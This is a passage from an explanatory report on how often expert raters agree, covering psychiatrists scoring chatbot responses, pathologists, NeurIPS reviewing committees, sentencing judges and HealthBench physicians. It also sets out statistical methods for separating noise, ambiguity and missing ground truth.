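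The interviews make this account plausible, but they don't show how much of the disagreement it explains. People can give sincere reasons for their scores afterwards even if other things influenced them. The rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement over boundaries. It reserves a 2 for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 for one that clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so two people with the same outlook could score it differently.

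One piece of evidence for C's consistent outlook seems to rest on a mistake. Jafari and colleagues cite C's high scores on the harm factors as evidence that C saw the responses as the most harmful as well as the least helpful. But in the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means no chance of harm. If C followed the rubric, C considered the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, which is harder to reconcile with the strict outlook the paper describes.

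Repeat ratings would have been a better test. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have repeated their own scores. Pathologists reading atypia often contradicted themselves on a second reading, and without it their disagreement with each other might also have looked like a difference in standards. The steady gap between A and C is unlikely to be random, but it could partly reflect how they each use a five-point scale.

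Three psychiatrists are enough to show that trained experts with a shared rubric can disagree this much. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat the study. But because only one person represents each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from the habits of the person who holds it. It also can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, especially since all three trained in the United States. The narrow 95% interval for the pooled ICC, from 0.245 to 0.293, is a poor guide to how much another three psychiatrists would agree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench verdicts, which came from many more physicians.

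### Borderline cases and missing tests

In several of these tasks, agreement was lowest near the boundary between two categories. Pathologists rated 35% of atypia cases as less severe and 17% as more severe. An editorial quoted in CLP's *Study Examines Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsies* explains that breast changes lie on a biological continuum, while doctors need separate categories to choose a treatment. Atypia also falls between other categories, so pathologists can rate it too low or too high, whereas they can only overstate a benign case or understate an invasive one.

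The same pattern appears in biopsies of the womb lining. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a systematic review, found the worst agreement for atypical hyperplasia, which lies between harmless thickening and cancer. But agreement on it ranged from 7.1% to 98.1% across six studies, so being a middle category doesn't determine how often pathologists will agree. Amyloid scans that readers disagree about tend to show intermediate amounts of amyloid, and the HealthBench physicians disagreed most often about responses of middling quality.

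Agreement also tends to be lower where no test or later event can show who was right. Rater B told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." A response might reassure someone today but delay their treatment for years, and a psychiatrist rating a single message will never find out. Clinicians who read scans or slides can learn from cases where surgery or further tests later showed the answer, which may help them settle on similar standards.

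PTSD has no blood test either, yet its kappa was 0.67, perhaps because the two centres that studied it were veterans' hospitals where nearly half the patients had it. Clinicians can learn to apply a list of symptoms consistently without knowing whether the list describes a single illness. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the example of fever, which clinicians can identify reliably even though patients with a fever may have different diseases.

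Researchers could partly check diagnoses of atypia by following women for years to see whether the panel's diagnoses or those of other pathologists better predicted cancer. But this wouldn't settle who was right about an individual slide, because atypia only raises the risk of cancer, and many women who have it never develop the disease.

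## How often do peer reviewers and court judges agree?

Two groups of reviewers agree only moderately on whether to publish the same scientific paper, and judges who read the same case file can impose very different sentences. Later events seldom show whether a rejection or a prison term was right, though they may reveal a wrong diagnosis.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested its reviewing twice. In 2014 its organisers picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

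| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5%.

The conference grew more than fivefold over the next few years, and many researchers complained that its reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, area chair (who recommended a decision) and senior area chair, and none of them knew that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35.1%.

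These two rates give a kappa of 1 − 0.230/0.351, or about 0.34. The 2014 counts give about 0.33, so there is no sign that reviewing became less consistent as the conference grew.

The result looks worse to an author. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. Random decisions would have raised that share to 77%. Rejections were more stable, with the other committee accepting the paper in only 14.9% of cases. Both percentages count the same 203 disagreements, but the second is lower because there were more than three times as many rejections as acceptances.

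The 23.0% disagreement rate may be slightly too low. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the calculation counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa is about 0.31. But leaving them out probably overstates the disagreement, because authors tend to withdraw papers with bad reviews, and both committees would have rejected many of them.

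### Agreement on the best papers

NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for talks and presents the rest only as posters. Area chairs also marked borderline decisions, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
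|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

(Beygelzimer and colleagues print 5.8% for disagreement about talks, but their counts give 48 papers out of 882, or 5.4%.)

The committees agreed on almost 95% of papers when choosing which ones deserved a talk, but their choices were close to random. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. The agreement rate was high because both committees left nearly every paper off their lists. Choosing talks may also be more subjective than scoring papers, because the chairs considered how many people a paper would interest as well as how good it was.

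### Why committees split

After the decisions, the organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. These shares are rough because only 18 papers drew responses from both sides, and the chairs who replied may have been more conscientious than those who didn't.

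Some splits had a cause that anyone could check. One committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In two cases, though, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. A mathematician can show that a proof fails, but deciding whether the paper is still worth publishing without it takes judgment.

Rushed or inexpert reviewing can't explain all the disagreement about quality. In a survey run alongside the experiment, researchers who had written several papers together ranked those papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. They presumably knew both papers better than any reviewer did.

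### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014 to estimate how much reviewers had in common. Their model splits each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half the variance in scores was particular to one reviewer's view of one paper.

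Cortes and Lawrence describe this half as subjective and note that reviewers have to judge novelty as well as rigour. But $\epsilon_{ij}$ also includes mistakes. If one reviewer overlooks an error in a proof that two others catch, the resulting high score looks the same in the model as a difference in taste.

The estimate of one half may also be too low. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers, which Cortes and Lawrence consider consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each average came from at least three reviewers, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The observed correlation may be lower because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper. If they persuade each other, the model counts their shared opinion as part of the paper's quality, even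 though another committee might disagree.

In 2021, discussion did little to bring separate committees closer to agreement. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and at 0.586 afterwards.

### Scores and later influence

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree without judging quality if both selected papers by the number of references they contain. They looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers in the seven years since, as a partial check on whether reviewers had chosen the right papers.

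For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers could identify poor papers but were bad at identifying good ones. The correlation was weak even among rejected papers, one of which collected more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

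The scores may have had some value despite the near-zero correlation. Accepted papers nearly all had high scores, which limits any correlation. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, because they depend on fashion and reputation, and a sound paper on a narrow topic may attract few. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts readers.

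### Journals

Agreement between journal reviewers is also low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, and the mean intraclass or similar correlation was 0.34.

Kappa was about twice as high at NeurIPS, but there it measured agreement between the decisions of whole committees rather than the opinions of individual reviewers. In 2021, the correlation between committees' first scores was 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers, that implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single reviewer, close to the journals' 0.34. Editors may also choose reviewers with different expertise, such as a statistician and a biologist, in which case some of the disagreement is by design.

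### Different questions about the same paper

A decision to publish combines several questions, some easier to check than others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, separated three of them. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

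Two scientists independently assessed 908 of the criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms compared | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Percent agreement and AC1 suggest that correctness is much easier to judge than significance. That is plausible, since anyone can see whether a graph lacks error bars, but the graph doesn't show how much they matter. Kappa, however, is higher for significance. Part of the gap in percent agreement arises because significance had three possible answers and correctness only two. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which adjusts for the number of possible answers, is still higher for correctness (0.72) than for significance (0.40).

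The counts show why kappa is so low for correctness. Both scientists accepted 743 criticisms as correct, both rejected about 36, and they split on the other 129 or so. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The 85.8% agreement therefore comes mostly from criticisms that both scientists accepted, and it is weak evidence of how well scientists can identify a mistaken one.

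The scientists agreed better on criticisms written by AI models than on those written by humans. If both scientists in a pair were equally strict, the kappas imply that the second confirmed the first's verdict of "incorrect" about half the time for AI criticisms and about a fifth of the time for human ones. Kim and colleagues had told the AI models to support each criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources, which may have made mistakes easier to check. A criticism also counted as correct only if it was clearly stated, so two scientists could agree about the facts but disagree about whether the wording was clear.

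The NeurIPS data show a similar contrast between questions. In 2014, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 for quality but only 0.27 for likely impact, although reviewers had just two options for impact, which would lower the correlation. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The two sets agreed on 96% of papers, but kappa was only 0.11.

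Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they notice different things. Kim and colleagues used an AI model to match reviewers' criticisms, and estimated that a second human reviewer raised 26% of the points a first one had made. If one reviewer criticizes the statistics and another criticizes the choice of samples, both may be right.

About 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of a paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from different human reviewers. Although the AI models agreed more often, scientists judged 82% to 86% of their criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

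### Fifty judges and twenty case files

Judges seldom decide the same case independently, so disagreement between them is harder to measure. In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, arranged an experiment on their own sentencing. Fifty judges received identical reports on convicted defendants and gave the sentence they would have imposed (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Twenty of the cases came from real files and represented the courts' ordinary work.

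In an extortion case, judges' sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. At least twelve judges imposed 15 years or more and at least twelve imposed 8 years or less, so the spread was not due to one or two unusual judges.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all. Some disagreement is likely in so large a group, because even if 95% of judges favoured prison in every case, 45 of them would all agree only about 10% of the time. But many of the splits were much wider. In eight cases, at least twelve judges chose prison and at least twelve chose probation or a fine.

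Almost all the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and milder in others, so persuading the harshest judges to be more lenient would have removed little of the disagreement. Judges with more than five years on the federal bench differed about as widely as the whole group, even on familiar kinds of crime.

Judges may take less care when no real person will go to prison. Partridge and Eldridge accept that this could have exaggerated the disagreement, but they doubt that it did so by much, since it should have mattered least for experienced judges sentencing familiar crimes. The experiment also left out one source of disagreement, because in practice different probation officers might describe the same defendant differently.

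### What is a sentence for?

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) extended the approach to the whole country in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. They interviewed 264 federal judges in 1979 and analysed the answers of 208, who had each sentenced 16 fictional offenders. Each case was a bank robbery or a fraud, and the judges knew only seven facts about it, such as the offender's age, criminal record and plea.

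| Source of variation | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Overall differences between judges | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 34% | 44% | 58% |

The interactions arise mainly because judges weighed the same facts differently. For instance, only some treated robbery as much worse than fraud. Because each judge sentenced each case only once, this row would also include any inconsistency within a single judge. A later section covers the division between these kinds of disagreement.

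For prison time, the analysis implies an ICC of about 0.46, higher than for the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses. But Clancy and colleagues gave each fact extreme values. An offender had either no record or a dozen arrests and four convictions, and the sum involved was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. Ordinary cases differ less, so the ICC for them would probably be lower. On the other hand, judges know more than seven facts about a real case, and some of the disagreement may have come from how they filled the gaps. Clancy and colleagues doubt this, citing research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on only about five factors.

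The judges also disagreed about the purpose of their sentences. For some of the cases, interviewers asked them to choose the sentence's main goal from deterring other people, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, keeping the offender off the streets, and retribution. A majority chose the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. For a young first offender who had pleaded guilty to a fraud involving less than $1,000, 55% chose rehabilitation and 15% chose deterring others.

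How checkable a sentence is depends on which goal the judge chooses. If the goal is to stop an offender from committing more crimes, researchers can compare how many similar offenders are convicted again after short and long terms. If the goal is retribution, no later event can show that eight years was too many. Two judges with different goals may agree about every fact in the file and still give different sentences.

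### Comparing judges who never see the same case

Outside experiments, normally only one judge sentences each defendant, so a judge whose sentences are harsh on average may be a harsh judge or may have had more serious cases. If a court assigns cases at random, though, every judge should get about the same mix over time. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback treat random assignment as a natural experiment for measuring differences between federal judges.

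Suppose two judges in the same courthouse are each randomly assigned 100 cases, and one sends 70% of defendants to prison while the other sends 50%. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. If both judges had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 20% of them.

They might have disagreed on many more. In general, if two judges imprison shares $p$ and $q$ of the same defendants, the share on which they disagree, $d$, satisfies

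$$|p-q| \le d \le \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

If one judge imprisons 70% of defendants and another imprisons 50%, they could disagree on anywhere from 20% to 80% of the same cases. Two judges who each imprison half of all defendants could agree on every case or on none. Comparing the averages of randomly assigned judges shows differences in overall severity but misses disagreements that cancel out. In the Second Circuit experiment, nearly every judge was tough on some cases and mild on others, so a comparison of averages would have missed most of the disagreement.

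Even so, the averages can differ widely. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared US asylum decisions. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If both had decided the same claims at these rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. This pair is extreme, so it doesn't show how often two typical judges would disagree. Asylum claims rest partly on questions that have a right answer, such as whether an applicant's account of past threats is true, but the judge usually can't investigate abroad and must decide largely on how credible the applicant seems.

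Since 1987, guidelines have restricted judges' choice of sentence in federal criminal courts. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, which draws on hundreds of thousands of court records, finds that large differences between judges remain.

### Why appeal judges seldom dissent

Appeal courts seem to offer better evidence because several judges hear the same case. In the United States, a panel of three judges normally hears a federal appeal. Most decisions are unanimous, but that doesn't mean the judges nearly always reach the same view.

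Judges on a panel discuss the case before they decide, so their votes are not independent. A judge with mild doubts may also join the majority because writing a dissent takes time, annoys colleagues and rarely changes the result.

Suppose a court hears 100 appeals. In 80 the answer is obvious, and in the other 20 each judge is equally likely to favour either side. Three judges will privately agree on about 5 of the 20 and split two to one on about 15. If four out of five outvoted judges go along with the majority, the court will publish 3 dissents. But a second panel hearing the same appeals would reach a different result in about 10 of them, so the 3% dissent rate would understate how often the result depends on which judges hear the appeal.

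For 24 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021, one committee was unanimously in favour of acceptance and another was unanimously against it. Anyone who saw only one of the two committees would have thought the decision was easy.

Talking to colleagues doesn't necessarily teach judges a common standard, either. Judges in the Eastern District of New York had for years consulted two colleagues before sentencing. For the Second Circuit experiment they worked alone, and their sentences still differed widely. Partridge and Eldridge took this as a reason to doubt that consultation leads judges towards a common approach, though they presumed it brought sentences in real cases closer together.

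Appeal judges also often answer a narrower question than trial judges do. When reviewing an eight-year sentence, they may ask only whether the law allowed it and whether the trial judge followed the proper procedure. A judge who would have imposed five years and one who would have imposed twelve can both vote to uphold it.

The mix of appeals also affects how often judges dissent. Parties often settle or give up when the law is clear, which leaves the court with harder cases that judges are more likely to disagree on. But a prisoner with little to lose may appeal on hopeless grounds, and three judges will easily agree to reject the appeal. A court could therefore have fewer dissents than another simply because it hears more hopeless cases. A court could find out how often its judges would agree independently by recording each judge's view before the panel meets, or by giving some appeals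 to two panels, as NeurIPS did with papers.

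## What causes raters to disagree, and how can the causes be told apart?

Rater noise, underspecification and missing ground truth can all produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone can't show why raters disagree. To find out, researchers need more data, such as extra ratings, a second answer from the same rater, or the raters' reasons.

### Three ways to agree 73% of the time

Suppose two raters answer a set of yes-no questions and agree on 73% of them. This could happen in at least three ways.

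**Slips** are independent mistakes that raters make on questions that all have a right answer. By the earlier formula, raters who are each right 84% of the time agree 73% of the time.

**Coin tosses.** Raters never make mistakes, but a share $u$ of the questions has no right answer, and raters toss a coin for those. They agree on all the other questions and on half of these, so

$$a = (1-u) + \frac{u}{2} = 1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

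and an agreement rate of 0.73 gives $u = 0.54$.

**Two readings.** The wording allows two readings, which give opposite answers on a share $v$ of the questions. Half of all raters always use one reading and half always use the other. Two raters chosen at random share a reading half the time, and then they agree on everything. Otherwise they agree only on the share $1-v$. This gives

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-v) = 1 - \frac{v}{2}$$

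so $v$ is also 0.54.

More data can narrow down the explanation.

| | Slips | Coin tosses | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Three raters all agree | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four raters split two against two | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| A rater repeats her own answer | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| Agreement within particular pairs of raters | About 73% for every pair | About 73% for every pair | 100% or 46% |

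Adding a third rater doesn't help tell the causes apart, because for yes-no questions the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often three raters will all agree. A fourth rater does help. If raters are right 84% of the time, two of the four will seldom be wrong on the same question, so even splits are rarer than they would be with coin tosses. Repeating questions shows whether raters are reading them in two different ways, because each rater sticks to one reading. Comparing pairs of raters also shows this, since some pairs always agree and others agree less than half the time.

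However, the calculation for slips assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose 46% are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and 54% are so hard that everyone guesses. Every question has a right answer, but the ratings look exactly as they would if the hard questions had none and raters tossed coins, no matter how many people answer or how often. It is therefore impossible to tell from ratings alone whether a question has no answer or has one that nobody can work out. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a later test or a rater with better information.

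### Tests for each cause

Researchers can also change one condition at a time and see whether disagreement falls. The table shows what each cause predicts.

| Test | Rater noise | Underspecification | Missing ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rater the same item again after she has forgotten it | Slips change, but mistakes from lack of skill may recur | She repeats her answer if she reads the item the same way | She repeats her answer if she has a settled view |
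| Supply missing information | Little change | Disagreement falls if the gap caused it | Little change |
| State the intended reading | Little change | Disagreement falls if the wording caused it | Little change |
| Use more expert raters, or allow more time | Disagreement falls | Little change, unless experts fill the gap in the same way | Little change |
| Have raters exchange reasons | Someone notices a mistake | Raters discover that they answered different questions | Raters understand each other and still disagree |

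Suppose two physicians disagree about whether a chatbot should have told a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. If one of them changes her answer when she sees the exchange again a month later, she may have overlooked something the first time. If both repeat their answers but agree once they learn that the user is 24 and had just been lifting weights, they were missing information. If they agree once someone defines "emergency", the criterion was vague. If they still disagree, they may differ in how many unnecessary ambulance calls they would accept to avoid missing one heart attack.

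Even then, a stable false belief can look like a stable value. One of the physicians may have learned, wrongly, that people under 40 don't have heart attacks. She would give the same answer every time, whatever the wording and however long she had to think. More experienced colleagues wouldn't expose the mistake if they had trained at the same school. Her reasons might, but only if she stated the belief and somebody checked it against medical records. The three psychiatrists' interviews about their clinical outlooks also leave open whether their differences came from values or false beliefs.

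A rater who compares the same two essays twice and changes their answer may have made a mistake, or may think the essays are equally good. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found stable disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, but this finding can't show whether people disagree about the inference or about what "follows" means. Some may require strict logic, while others may accept whatever a sensible reader would assume.

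Researchers can also check whether answers vary with the raters' backgrounds. Kraus and Kroll give the example of deciding whether a sentence is evaluative religious speech. They expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but to disagree about a sentence that laments the misery in some men's eyes and ends "Bless them!", depending partly on where they come from and who they are. Random slips wouldn't produce such a pattern, but different values, different understandings of "evaluative religious speech", or unequal familiarity with the subject could.

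### When raters explain their answers

Raters' explanations sometimes show that they never disagreed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists independently answer each of 500 questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, using the patients' records. The two answers matched directly on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the rest and found the answers interchangeable or equivalent in 39.2% of the cases that the review settled. Counting those as matches would raise agreement to about 76%. The haematologist judged 36.4% of the settled cases to be clinically insignificant disagreements and 8.4% to be clinically significant ones. These labels describe how much a disagreement matters but not what caused it.

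Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let crowdworkers discuss their disagreements in a text chat. In one task, the workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, and official guidelines settled the answer. After the discussion, each worker privately chose a final answer or marked the case as irresolvable.

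Across 308 discussions, groups of workers were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, contradictory evidence or a fuzzy definition. Discussion could reveal a fuzzy definition without fixing it, because the workers couldn't ask whoever had written the question what it meant. Some workers on the task about places said that checking the written definition had settled their dispute, while some on the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition.

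These explanations are imperfect evidence, because workers gave them after the discussion. A group that failed to agree might blame the question even if one member had been stubborn. Workers also had a reason to agree, since the researchers offered a bonus of $0.50 for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the correct answer.

The researchers knew the right answers for 25 of the sentences about places, and on these, workers were more accurate after discussion than before. Two smaller comparison groups, of 26 and 24 people, reconsidered their answers without discussion. Their accuracy did not detectably improve, even when they could see that others disagreed. If most mistakes had been momentary slips, a second look should have corrected some of them, so misunderstood guidelines or overlooked details seem more likely causes. However, the comparison groups were too small to rule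 out a modest benefit from a second look.

### Disputes about sleep stages

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, examined whether experts' disagreements also disappear when they explain their judgments. The experts read overnight sleep recordings, using brain waves and other signals to assign each 30-second window to one of five stages, such as rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Thirty-six readers, most of them registered sleep technologists, formed twelve panels of three, and each panel read one patient's overnight recording.

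The readers first worked independently, and at least one member of the panel disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). The panels then held three rounds of adjudication. In each round, one reader saw the others' answers and reasons without knowing who had written them, classified the disputed windows again, and cited at least one rule from the guidelines. In an earlier trial with face-to-face meetings, dominant or apparently senior experts could sway the others.

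Adjudication resolved 63% of the disputes without any new information about the patient and left 1,667 unresolved. The study had no group that read the windows again without adjudication, so we don't know how many readers would have changed their answers anyway. It also had no independent record of the true sleep stage, so we can't tell whether the agreed answers were more accurate. The changes could matter to patients because doctors use the share of sleep classified as REM in diagnosis, and that share changed by between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points.

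Some disputes probably began because readers saw the same signal at different sizes. Readers could adjust how large each signal appeared on the screen, and panels disagreed more often when only some members had done so. Whether only some members had adjusted the size didn't predict which disputes would remain unresolved after adjudication. In the earlier trial, changing the display sometimes ended a dispute without any argument.

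The best predictor of a lasting dispute was that only some panel members cited a particular feature of the recording, such as slow brain waves. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disagreements about specific features best explain why disputes persist. This explanation is partly circular, because the guidelines link features to stages, so readers who choose different stages will normally cite different features. The reasons readers give are still useful for finding which rules cause the most trouble.

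Panels whose members had different amounts of experience also disagreed more, both before and after adjudication. But there were only twelve panels, and each read a different patient's recording, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the difficulty of the recording.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Another approach divides up the variation in the ratings. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several kinds of variability in professional judgment, and Borgohain and Mariathas apply these distinctions to the HealthBench data. Level noise is the difference in how harsh or lenient raters are overall. Pattern noise arises when raters respond differently to particular cases, as when one judge is hard on fraud and another on robbery. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times.

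For example, two teachers might each mark two essays out of 10 twice, several months apart.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 7, then 9 | 7, then 5 | 7 |
| Teacher B | 4, then 6 | 8, then 6 | 6 |

Teacher A marks one point higher than Teacher B on average, which is level noise. A prefers the first essay and B prefers the second, which is pattern noise. Each teacher's mark for the same essay also changes by two points when they mark it again, which is occasion noise. With so few marks, chance could produce all three differences, so studies need many more.

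In a larger study, we can write each rating as

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + c_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $c_i$ is how much item $i$ differs from it, $b_j$ is rater $j$'s general leniency, $d_{ij}$ is that rater's stable reaction to that item, and $e_{ijt}$ is what changes on occasion $t$. The variances of $b$, $d$ and $e$ measure level, pattern and occasion noise. These variances are called variance components.

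Two ratings of an item by the same rater differ only in $e$, so their average squared difference is $2\sigma_e^2$. Ratings by two different raters also differ in $b$ and $d$, so theirs is $2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2)$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives occasion noise as a share of all noise:

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For yes-no answers, the share of noise that is occasion noise is the rate at which raters disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other. Pathologists failed to repeat their own diagnosis of atypia 47% of the time, and a second pathologist failed to match it 57% of the time. This suggests that roughly four-fifths of the noise in diagnosing atypia was occasion noise.

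Researchers can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise without repeated ratings. In the study of 208 federal judges, level noise, the overall differences between judges, made up 21% of the variance in prison time. Interactions made up another 34%, which was pattern and occasion noise combined. Adjusting for each judge's general severity would have removed the 21% but left the 34%.

These kinds of noise don't match the causes of disagreement one to one. Noise in this sense includes principled differences, so it is broader than rater noise. In the example at 73% agreement, the slips and the coin tosses would both appear as occasion noise, while the two readings and stable differences in taste would both appear as pattern noise. A rater could be harsh overall because of poor training, a different understanding of the scale, or high standards.

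### Why do the HealthBench physicians disagree?

HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025) attributes disagreement between physicians to several causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in specialty and tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much such factors contributed by dividing the variance in the verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
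|---|---|
| Which physician graded the response | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share, which measures level noise, is small. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share shows that responses meet some criteria more often than others, which isn't disagreement.

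Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses. If one response tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians can judge the two responses differently while agreeing with each other about each one.

We can estimate the size of this overlap from the disagreement rate. For yes-no verdicts, the within-case variance is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is about 0.22, so disagreement of all kinds accounts for a variance of about 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. At least 20 of the 81.8 percentage points must therefore come from differences between responses that physicians recognised in the same way.

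Physicians may have different standards even though the physician's share is small, because a physician who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about hedging can look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, about half of the 15.8% attributed to the criterion shifted to this variation. Physicians may therefore differ more in how they apply particular criteria than in how strict they are overall.

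### Missing information and uncertain medicine

For 8,526 of the cases, Borgohain and Mariathas had labels from a separate group process in which physicians classified the uncertainty in each user's question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

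Uncertainty in the medical evidence made almost no difference to how much raters disagreed. The most natural interpretation is that experts can agree on how to answer a question even when nobody knows the underlying fact. For example, if a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines and the trials conflict, two physicians can agree that a good response should say the evidence is inconclusive.

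Raters can also disagree because a question leaves out information. If a parent asks about a dose of medicine without giving the child's weight, one physician may approve of a response that offers a general range, while another thinks the chatbot should have asked for the weight first. They disagree about how the chatbot should respond without the weight, even though both know the correct dose for any given weight.

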